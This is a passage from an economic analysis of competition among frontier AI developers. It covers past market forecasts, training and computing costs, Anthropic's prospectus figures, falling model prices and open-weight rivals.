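| Open models will outcompete Google and OpenAI (Sernau, April 2023) | Open models' share of business use rose to 19%. | They take 4% of business spending. | No date set |
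| Makers of the best 2025–26 models will be out of reach (Anthropic, April 2023) | | | All of it, until the models of 2027 and later |
| Competing with OpenAI in training is hopeless (Altman, June 2023) | Probably, for a start-up with $10 million | For well-funded rivals | |
| The best models tend towards natural monopoly (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) | A few firms lead, and competition behind them is strong. | No single producer emerged, and one index fell for three years. | Monopoly, with no date set |
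| Three or four firms (Amodei, February 2026) | Three firms take 95% of API spending. | | No date set |
| Models become a utility (Grogan, March 2026) | Use of open models grew. | Spending and valuations moved the other way. | No date set |
| OpenAI–Anthropic duopoly, with Meta passing Google (SemiAnalysis, July 2026) | The duopoly, on API spending | The duopoly, among consumers | Meta, by January 2027 |
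| Anthropic–Google race (Pejic, December 2026) | | | All of it, with no date set |

Sernau's memo was partly right. OpenAI did lack a moat in the business market, where it now earns less than Anthropic, but it lost the lead to another closed model rather than to a free one. His argument about price also applied only if the free model was about as good. Businesses' willingness to pay for closed models suggests that they did not think free models were about as good for their most valuable work.

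Altman's remark is the clearest case of a forecast whose accuracy depends on how it is read. As a claim about all rivals, it had failed by October 2024, by which time 14 companies had passed GPT-4. As a claim about start-ups with $10 million, it has held up better. The obvious counterexample is DeepSeek, which reported spending less than $6 million to train a model that rivalled OpenAI's. But such estimates usually cover only the final training run and leave out spending on trial runs and staff.

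Grogan's forecast has done worst so far among the recent ones, though it is only nine months old. He expected application companies to displace the model developers, but the leading developers' share of business spending on AI rose from 50% to 69% in the year to September, according to Menlo Ventures. He also attributed Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February to circular deals with its cloud suppliers, yet in the autumn its shares were priced at a total of $1.5 trillion. This part of his forecast may still come true, because high valuations do not always last, as happened with the prices investors paid for fibre networks in 1999.

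The table omits the regulators' warnings because they contained no checkable prediction. The regulators' main fear was that large companies would withhold supplies from competitors. In the one prominent test of this, if SemiAnalysis is right, Google instead supplied Anthropic so generously that it harmed its own research. But Google also owns part of Anthropic, so the episode fits the regulators' concern that a few large companies have a stake in most of the field.

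No leader has yet held more than half of a market for the ten years that the test for durable dominance requires. ChatGPT has already failed the test by users, because its share fell below half about 40 months after its release, but it could still pass by sessions. Anthropic first exceeded half of business API spending in 2026, so it could pass in 2036 at the earliest.

Anthropic's pitch to investors is the forecast with the most at stake, and it will soon be testable. It predicted that companies outside the leading group would not catch up after the 2025 generation of models. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, grew from 1.6% to 15.2% of the app market in the year to January 2026, according to Fortune. This does not contradict the forecast, which allowed for newcomers gaining ground while the 2025 models were in use. The forecast will have failed if a company outside the leading group, such as Meta,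 trains one of the best models of 2027 or 2028.

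## Computing costs and the number of frontier developers

Whether a company outside the leading group can train one of the best models of 2027 or 2028 depends largely on cost. Published figures range from under $6 million, which DeepSeek reported for one model, to roughly $900 billion, which Anthropic has agreed to pay over two decades, mostly for computing. The figures differ so much because they count different things. A company pays for months of experiments, then for the final training run that produces the model it releases, and then for inference, which means running the model to answer requests. Experiments and training are fixed costs, while inference costs grow with use.

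### The final training run

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated the cost of the final training run for 45 models, each among the ten trained with the most computing power when it was released. The estimates include electricity and the part of the hardware's cost that corresponds to the share of its working life each run used. Epoch AI found that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a leading model from 2023 would have cost about 14 times as much to train as one from 2020.

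Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to chart the record cost of an AI training run. The cost rose from under $1 million a decade ago to a few million dollars for the models of 2020, tens of millions for GPT-4 in 2023, and hundreds of millions by July 2026. The 2026 figure is about ten times the cost of GPT-4 after inflation, so the record has roughly doubled every year since 2023, a little slower than before.

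These estimates are rough. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert a model's training calculations into dollars like this:

cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × rent per chip-hour

Suppose a run needs 10²⁵ calculations on chips that have a peak of about 10¹⁵ a second, achieve 25% of that peak and rent for $2 an hour. The run takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million. Denain and Wu allow for 15% to 35% of peak and $1.50 to $3 an hour, so the same run could cost about $12 million to $56 million.

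How an estimate counts hardware matters even more. If a company buys a $10 billion cluster that lasts four years and trains a model on it for 90 days, the run's share of the hardware cost is about $620 million, but the company still needed $10 billion to buy the cluster. Dario Amodei's 2024 prediction of $5 billion to $10 billion for a single run by 2025 or 2026 was about ten times too high by Epoch's method. It looks much more accurate if he meant the purchase price of the hardware.

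### The experiments behind it

Denain and Wu, who work with Epoch, compared final training runs with all research computing at OpenAI and at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had just listed in Hong Kong.

| Company and period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
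| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The rest went to trial runs, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. If DeepSeek's final run was a similar share of its research computing, its $6 million model would have needed between $27 million and $63 million of computing in total, which is still far less than OpenAI's budget.

### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

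Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, gave outsiders their best view yet of a frontier developer's costs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported first-half revenue of $16.28 billion and a cost of $2.4 billion to serve customers. He also reported $9.7 billion in research and development, about 60% of revenue, which he described as spending on computing and infrastructure.

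That description is probably wrong. The two costs add up to $12.1 billion, but *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts computing and infrastructure at 55% of first-half revenue, or about $9 billion. The $9.7 billion is more likely Anthropic's entire research budget, including staff. Personnel cost Anthropic $1.9 billion in the second quarter alone, so salaries and share awards could easily account for the difference.

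If all of the $2.4 billion was computing, about $6.6 billion was left for everything else. Most of that presumably went on research, and some on Anthropic's own use of Claude. Research computing was therefore nearer 40% of revenue than 60%. Both figures are far above the 15% of revenue that Anthropic spent on serving customers.

The ratio of revenue to computing has moved quickly. The first-quarter figures below are what remains after subtracting the second quarter from the half-year.

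| Period | Revenue | Computing | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | about $2.3 billion | about $0.50 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic added third-quarter results in an amended filing on 2 November. It bought about half of that quarter's computing, $5 billion worth, under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its multi-year contracts (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Partly as a result, it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

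OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first nine months and would reach $29 billion for the year if its fourth quarter matched its third. Spread evenly over the year, OpenAI's commitment is $12.5 billion a quarter. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or roughly 80 cents per dollar of computing, compared with $1.72 for Anthropic.

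### Why the totals for commitments differ

Reporters arrived at very different totals for Anthropic's future spending commitments. One reason, according to Rijo, is that the October filing left the grand total blank. Readers had to add up separate lines, and they chose different ones. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) combined deals starting in 2026 and 2027 with capacity starting later. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) added up seven contracts. A figure of $750 billion had appeared before the filing, in a *Wall Street Journal* report on a draft, according to *Anthropic's S-1 compute plans are 'highly uncertain', analyst says* (Dina, 2026).

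The official totals come from the amendments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) covers the first amendment, and its *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) covers the second, dated 10 November.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing only |
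| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | Deals worth $417 billion starting in 2026–27, plus capacity starting in 2028–31 |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven service contracts and equipment leases |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing plus chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | EconoTimes | All purchases and leases, including those signed after September and leases not yet begun |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, updated |

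The official total of $895.4 billion includes about $214 billion for deals that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions, which leaves about $682 billion of firmer obligations. It omits a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed price. Depending on what one counts, the total ranges from under $700 billion to more than $1 trillion.

The payment schedule is a better guide to the next few years than the total. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If revenue stayed at that level, these commitments alone would use up all of it. Another $381 billion is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

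OpenAI's commitments may be as large. Writing in *AI* in September, Parekh (2026) put them at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $517 billion. Anthropic's figure has since grown by almost three-quarters, partly through new deals and partly because the company's own total includes more than Parekh's. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, nobody can say which company has committed more under the same definition.

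### How many developers the spending implies

If John Sutton's model of competition through quality fits AI, developers' spending should grow with the market. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's computing costs grew about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's revenue also tripled in the year to August 2026, according to Epoch AI, so its computing costs grew about as fast as its sales, as the model predicts.

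Anthropic fits less well, because its revenue rose 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026 while its computing bill rose about fourfold. A fixed cost that grows this much more slowly than revenue should leave room for more firms. But the difference may be temporary, since computing costs grew faster than revenue in the third quarter and Anthropic has already signed contracts for much more computing.

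Amodei's account of his own decisions also supports the model, because he chooses how much to spend on computing according to how large he expects the market to be. According to EconoTimes, he told the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that buying too little computing would send customers to competitors and buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He has to order capacity years ahead, so he plans around a forecast near the bottom tenth of the range he thinks possible.

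It is less certain that spending buys quality that customers will pay for. Businesses pay a premium for closed models, which suggests that they value quality. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about the industry, attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip and trouble over data retention, so the slowdown is weak evidence on its own.

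However, the companies that spend the most on computing do not always earn the most. Epoch AI judges that in 2025 Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing than OpenAI, and that Google was close to OpenAI. Yet businesses now spend more on Anthropic's model APIs than on OpenAI's or Google's. Companies seem to need a certain amount of computing to compete near the frontier, but among those that have it, other factors decide who earns the money. Microsoft's losses on Bing are a similar case.

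In the model, each of N equal firms keeps 1/N of its revenue to cover fixed costs, so we can also use Anthropic's accounts to estimate how many firms the market would support. If its research budget of 60% of revenue were typical, the market would support 1.7 firms. If we count only research computing, at 40% of revenue, it would support 2.5. But Anthropic kept about 85% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, and the model would produce that margin only with 1.2 firms. At least three companies compete for the same customers, so the model's account of pricing is wrong for this market. One likely reason is that customers don't regard the companies' AI models as interchangeable.

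A simple budget calculation avoids that problem. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion. If 85% of that were left for fixed costs, they would have about $92 billion a year. A research programme as large as Anthropic's in the first half of 2026 costs $19.4 billion a year, so $92 billion would pay for almost five, or just over two if each cost twice as much.

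The calculation leaves out other companies' revenue, which would raise the number, and the cost of sales staff and free users, which would lower it. A reasonable estimate is that two to four developers can cover their costs with AI revenue. Epoch AI counts five companies at the frontier of computing: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. Google, Meta and SpaceX have other businesses to draw on, so they can keep competing even if their AI revenue doesn't cover their AI costs.

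### What could make room for more firms

The strongest reason to expect more competitors is that they can imitate the leaders. If about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to finding out what works, a follower that already knew could, in principle, build a similar model for a tenth of the cost. Followers learn from publications and rumours, and they can train on a leader's outputs, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

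Denain and Wu looked for signs of copying in their data. A company that copies should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax spent 22.6% on them, but that falls to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai's 12.3% was close to OpenAI's share. They consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

Copying has also earned followers relatively little revenue. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Imitators may keep the market behind the frontier crowded without increasing the number of firms at the frontier, unless customers decide last year's quality is good enough.

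Renting also weakens the inference, because Sutton's model treats spending on quality as sunk, and a developer that rents by the month can stop spending. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their hardware, and Tully found that Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. But the largest contracts do not allow that. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts that Tully added up, and must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. It could get flexible computing in the third quarter, but only at a much higher price. A newcomer without a long record of revenue would probably have to pay that price for all its computing.

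Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of quality, which helps companies with small budgets. But leading companies can use them too, and their own models may increasingly develop them. Anthropic wrote in the amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its progress. If AI systems do more of the research, a company's supply of computing will limit how much research it can do, and outsiders will find it harder to catch up by relying on a few clever people.

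Diminishing returns would also increase the number of firms, because in Sutton's model a market can support more firms when the cost of improving quality rises quickly. Nobody has a reliable measure of quality as customers see it, so the model's figures can't yet be applied to AI.

An agreement among developers could also end the race. Amodei has called for them to slow frontier development together, although Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. A limit on spending would make it easier for smaller companies to keep up, but antitrust authorities usually distrust agreements between competitors to spend less on their products.

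### Who supplies the computing

Few companies sell computing to AI developers. Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else. Google and Amazon design their own, and Google's are becoming a serious alternative to Nvidia's. Shipments of Google's chips through Broadcom, a chip company, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, whoever designs them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that the chips need. Memory's share of the cost of a chip's components has risen from 52% to 63% since early 2024. A shortage of manufacturing capacity or memory raises costs for every developer.

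The large cloud companies both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing. Axios reported in *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) that in April 2026 Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, and Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more. If Amazon invests the full amount, its investment will equal about a quarter of Anthropic's promised spending. Google and Microsoft are also investors and suppliers, and they both use Anthropic's models and compete with it. SpaceX has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029.

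Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from its orders. So far the suppliers have mostly been generous, and Google appears to have run short itself after leasing chips to Anthropic. Anthropic is also partly protected by software it wrote to move work between chips from four makers. It says the software took years to build, so a newcomer would start out more dependent on one supplier.

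Upstream concentration has helped companies already near the front get financing. According to Forlini, Broadcom could provide $42 billion of financing for Anthropic's dedicated data centres, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Separately, banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a company that buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom will cover losses on the $63 billion lease if Anthropic defaults. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on frontier developers.

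Getting enough computing is harder for a new developer. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and Anthropic's Amazon deal alone covers up to five gigawatts. The world has enough computing for more developers, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only about 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025. However, a handful of cloud companies own much of the rest, and some of them train their own frontier models. Because several suppliers compete for large customers, no single one can keep a newcomer out, but the newcomer probably needs at least one of them as a backer. The suppliers' money is also limited, and Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

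Like the companies that built fibre networks in the 1990s, AI developers and their suppliers are paying for capacity years before they know whether customers will want it. But the cables left by a bankrupt fibre company work for decades, while AI chips are outdated within a few years. A rival that bought a failed AI developer's sites in 2030 would get useful buildings and power connections, but would soon have to pay for new chips, and servers account for about 60% of the cost of owning an AI data centre.

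## Falling prices for AI models

Developers can keep buying this much computing only if customers keep paying for AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, yet business customers complained in 2026 that their bills were too high. Both can be true because "the price of AI" can mean three things. One is the lowest price of a fixed level of capability, such as that of an earlier model. Another is the list price a developer posts for a million tokens of its best model. The third is the bill for a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses.

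Suppose last year's best model cost $10 per million tokens and used 10,000 tokens on a task, so the task cost 10 cents. This year a small model does the same work with as many tokens at 50 cents per million, so the task costs half a cent. This year's best model costs $8 per million tokens but uses 100,000 because it works through the problem at length, so the task costs 80 cents. The price of last year's capability fell by 95% and the best model's list price fell by 20%, but the cost of using the best model for the task rose eightfold.

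### The price of a fixed level of capability

In 2024 the venture capital firm a16z estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling 10-fold each year. In November 2021 only GPT-3 could reach a certain score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later a small open-weight model reached the same score for 6 cents, a thousandth of the price. Of the four later studies in the table, only Roodman and Bye's found a faster decline.

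| Study | Period | What it follows | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a given test score, per question | 92% (13-fold) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of running a test at a given score | 80% to 90% (5- to 10-fold) |
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 to October 2026 | Price per token at equal capability, weighted by use | 71% |
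| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Price per token at equal capability, unweighted | 40% |

Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, studied the price of AI performance in mathematics, science and games of skill. In early 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model, did as well for 0.04 cents. Price declines were fastest when models had just reached a level of performance, at 66% a quarter, and slowed to 32% a quarter two years later.

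*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method. The other two studies built hedonic indexes, which estimate how much buyers pay for extra quality and remove that amount from price changes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used sales on OpenRouter, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from test scores.

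Estimates of the fall in price depend heavily on the choice of tests. Models may have seen some test questions in training, which would overstate their ability and so exaggerate the fall. Zhu's estimates of the annual fall ranged from 29% to 59%, depending on which tests were included and how errors in the scale were handled, and the lowest were consistent with no fall at all. A small model can also match a large one on one exam and trail it on others. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares Luna with GPT-5.5, which cost five times as much per token. Luna won 7 of 10 tests of professional and agent work but scored 41% to GPT-5.5's 82% on recalling details from long documents. A company with one narrow task could therefore see something like the 13-fold decline, while a company that needs a model for everything would see much less.

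Hardly any of the fall came from developers cutting the prices of existing models. Zhu found that posted prices for the same model fell only 7% a year. On OpenRouter, Zhang and colleagues found a price change in 3.5% of weekly observations. Prices fell mainly because new models offered more ability at a similar price, so the decline came in steps. Half of the total decline Zhu found came in February and September 2025, when the data first included cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. Zhu found no further fall from January to July 2026.

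### The list price of the best model

OpenAI's prices per million input tokens, the text a customer sends, follow a different pattern. The prices up to 2024 come from Du, and the GPT-5.5 price comes from *From BERT to Frontier Agents*. The latest two come from Popular AI's *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) and a price tracker's page, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

| Date | Model | Price per million input tokens |
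|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | GPT-3 | $60 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 |
| Late 2024 | o1 | $15 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 |

The price fell by more than 90% in two and a half years and has since risen by 60%. The table leaves out GPT-4.5, which OpenAI briefly offered in 2025 for $75. Other developers have raised prices too. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) wrote in May that the price of Google's AI was tripling each year.

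Some well-known estimates of the price decline mix up two of the three prices. Du's estimate of a 600-fold decline compares GPT-3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model that cost 10 cents in 2025, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* gets a 60-fold decline by comparing GPT-3 with Luna. The price of the best model fell 7.5-fold from 2021 to 2026.

Du also estimated that prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models, 1.55 years for mid-priced ones and 3.6 years for flagships, although the flagship trend explained only 3% of the variation. But Du defined a flagship as a model costing more than $5, so a successor priced at $4 would not count as one. A fall in flagship prices would therefore be hard to detect in this data.

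Competition among the leading AI companies became more visible in November 2026, when Anthropic cut the prices of its best models from $10 to $8 for input and from $50 to $40 for output, the text the model writes (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The new prices were 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at Anthropic's new prices. Matching prices are ambiguous evidence of competition, however, because mobile carriers also charged roughly equal prices in the early 1990s, when each area had only two carriers.

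### The bill for a finished task

Reasoning models generate many tokens of working before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on three tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the price of matching an older model fell. The range is rough because each test had only five to seven record-setting models. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on a set of puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test constant.

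Zhu could not establish that the cost of a task, adjusted for quality, had fallen. This is weak evidence against a decline, because Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months.

### What makes prices fall

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Developers have also found ways to get the same ability from less computing. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which cuts the calculations about 18-fold. Other developers train small models on the output of large ones, or serve many customers' requests in one batch so that chips spend less time idle.

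Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes from competition. Any company can host an open-weight model, so they assumed that hosts charge little more than cost and that falls in these prices mostly reflect technology. They divided that fall by the improvement in chips to isolate better algorithms, a term that covers smaller models and cheaper serving. They attributed any further fall in the prices of closed models to competition. Their estimates for the cheapest models at each score imply these annual factors, which multiply together:

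| | Science questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total fall in price | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The estimate for algorithms is similar in both columns, but the estimate for competition differs, and the total for science questions could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold. Some of the gain credited to algorithms may also come from hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have more memory and faster connections, which a count of calculations doesn't include.

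Du reached a more extreme result, attributing about 104% of the fall in cost to software and design and a slightly negative share to chips. But the 104% is a residual, the part of the fall that the measured inputs don't explain, so it would include thinner profit margins and subsidies as well as better software.

Du also found a break in the price trend in May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market with a very cheap model and OpenAI released GPT-4o. Du interpreted the break as the start of competition-driven pricing. The timing fits that explanation, but a change in trend doesn't show what caused it. Du also chose the date by searching for the strongest break, which makes the usual significance test too likely to find a significant one.

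None of these studies could measure how much of the price decline came from selling below full cost. Zhang and colleagues found that the developers of two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised their promotional prices once customers had adopted them. Anthropic had about 85% of its revenue left after paying to serve customers in the first half of 2026, so it was not selling tokens below the cost of producing them. But it made an operating loss in the third quarter after research and other expenses, so its investors were in effect paying part of its customers' costs.

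### Does training cost set the price?

The rising cost of training the best models should push prices up if developers pass it on. Du compared 18 models and found that a model costing 1% more to train had a price about 0.43% higher, which implies a price about 35% higher when the training cost doubles. Du concluded that developers pass on only part of the cost and spread the rest over more users.

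The data do not support that conclusion. Models that cost more to train also tend to be better, and customers pay more for better models whatever they cost to train. Du did not control for quality, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training cost from the effect of quality. The result also depends on the statistical method. Its p-value, the chance of a relationship at least this strong if none existed, was 0.050, and it rose to 0.071 under a method that allows for errors of uneven size.

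When Du compared models within the same company, the estimate dropped from 0.43% to 0.13%, but that comparison covered only 12 models from nine companies, far too few for a reliable estimate. Economic theory also gives reason for doubt, because training is a sunk cost, and the most profitable price afterwards depends on customers and rivals. Training cost affects prices mainly by determining how many developers can afford to compete.

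### Why customers paid more as prices fell

Customers used most of the savings to get better models. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability on OpenRouter fell 71% a year, but the average price that customers paid fell only 17%. Weekly volume on OpenRouter also grew nearly 14,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, much of it from software agents. OpenRouter was small at the start, so the whole market grew more slowly, but businesses' spending on AI still rose more than fivefold in the year to September 2026.

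Some of those businesses were unhappy about it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reported in June 2026 that Sam Altman had called worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". The consulting firm Bain had surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI, and 40% reported cost savings below 10%. An AI consultant told Axios that one client's finance chief had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates how a customer can run up a large bill despite a low price per token if its agents can use billions of tokens unsupervised.

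Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and that some open models were as good. Businesses had not switched on a large scale by the autumn, and Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half in the quarter after the complaints.

### How falling prices can reduce the number of firms

Developers pay for research and training out of gross margin, which is revenue minus the cost of serving customers. Suppose an industry has annual revenue of $125 billion and spends $25 billion serving customers, leaving a gross margin of $100 billion. If each developer has fixed costs of $20 billion a year, the industry can support five equal firms.

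| | Revenue | Cost of serving | Gross margin | Firms that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $125 billion | $25 billion | $100 billion | 5 |
| Prices and unit costs halve, volume rises by half | $94 billion | $19 billion | $75 billion | 3 |
| Prices halve, unit costs stay the same, volume rises by half | $94 billion | $38 billion | $56 billion | 2 |
| Prices and unit costs halve, volume triples | $188 billion | $38 billion | $150 billion | 7 |

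In the second row, customers pay half as much per token and use more tokens, but two firms have to leave. If technology does not lower the cost of serving, as in the third row, three have to leave. In the last row, the same price cut makes room for two more firms. When prices and unit costs both halve, volume has to double for the industry's total gross margin to stay the same.

Fixed costs can also rise with the market, as they do in Sutton's model. If the firms in the last row each raised their spending to $50 billion, the market could support only three. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. If all fixed costs grew that fast, gross margin would have to grow at the same rate to support the same number of developers.

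A developer also has little time to earn back what it spends on a model. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halved within 12 weeks of its launch period, and that newer models from other companies took most of the lost share. OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than most, but a developer that skips a generation to save money probably cannot rely on revenue from its old model for long.

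The example assumes equal firms. Some developers can cover AI losses with money from their other businesses, so low prices can drive out a developer with a good model and leave one with a weaker model and more cash.

### Falling prices in telecommunications

Long-distance and mobile prices both fell for years, but both markets ended up with a few large carriers. A forecaster could not have predicted from falling prices how many firms would remain.

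Falling revenue was a better warning. Long-distance revenue was already shrinking in the early 2000s, because low prices did not encourage enough extra calls to make up for the lower rates and the calls lost to mobile phones.

AI revenue was still growing quickly in the third quarter of 2026, so falling prices had not yet squeezed the industry in this way, but the November price cuts came later. To earn the same revenue from its best models at prices 20% lower, Anthropic has to sell 25% more tokens, and more than that if it also has to cover a rising computing bill.

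## Open-weight models as competitors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also have to compete with models that customers can download and run without paying the developer. A company can use one to sell AI services without training its own model, so the cost of training does less to limit the number of suppliers. How much this limits concentration depends on how good the downloadable models are, who pays to make them and what a customer needs to run one.

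### What a developer releases

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. An open-weight release consists of the weights, software settings and a licence. Most developers withhold their training data and much of their training code, so a customer can adapt the model but cannot repeat its training. A downloaded copy keeps working even if the developer changes the terms for later versions, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

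To host a model, a company loads the model's files onto AI chips and runs software that passes requests to the model and returns its answers. One chip may be enough for a small model. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes. It would need eight chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the files, and more to serve many people at once.

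Most people who want to use Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 will buy access to it, as The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* noted. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, roughly half the price of some American competitors. If a licence lets anyone host a model, cloud companies can undercut the developer until the price is close to the cost of computing.

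Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is stricter than the one it used for Kimi K2 in July 2025. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, the K2 licence only required very large products to display the model's name, while the K3 licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The threshold is $20 million of revenue a year, which almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Moonshot can therefore decide which large clouds sell K3 and on what terms.

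### Why companies give models away

Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models, charges customers to run them on its cloud. Meta had no comparable cloud business, but it earns its money from advertising, so it lost little revenue by giving away its Llama models. Giving them away also made it harder for rivals to charge for theirs. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss, in August 2025 and kept its best ones closed.

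Chinese developers also have government support. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that China's State Council had ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that leading Chinese developers were running heavy losses while supported by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Osaji (2026) argues that downloadable models are harder to earn money from, so China tries to make them cheaper to train, partly by controlling where companies build data centres.

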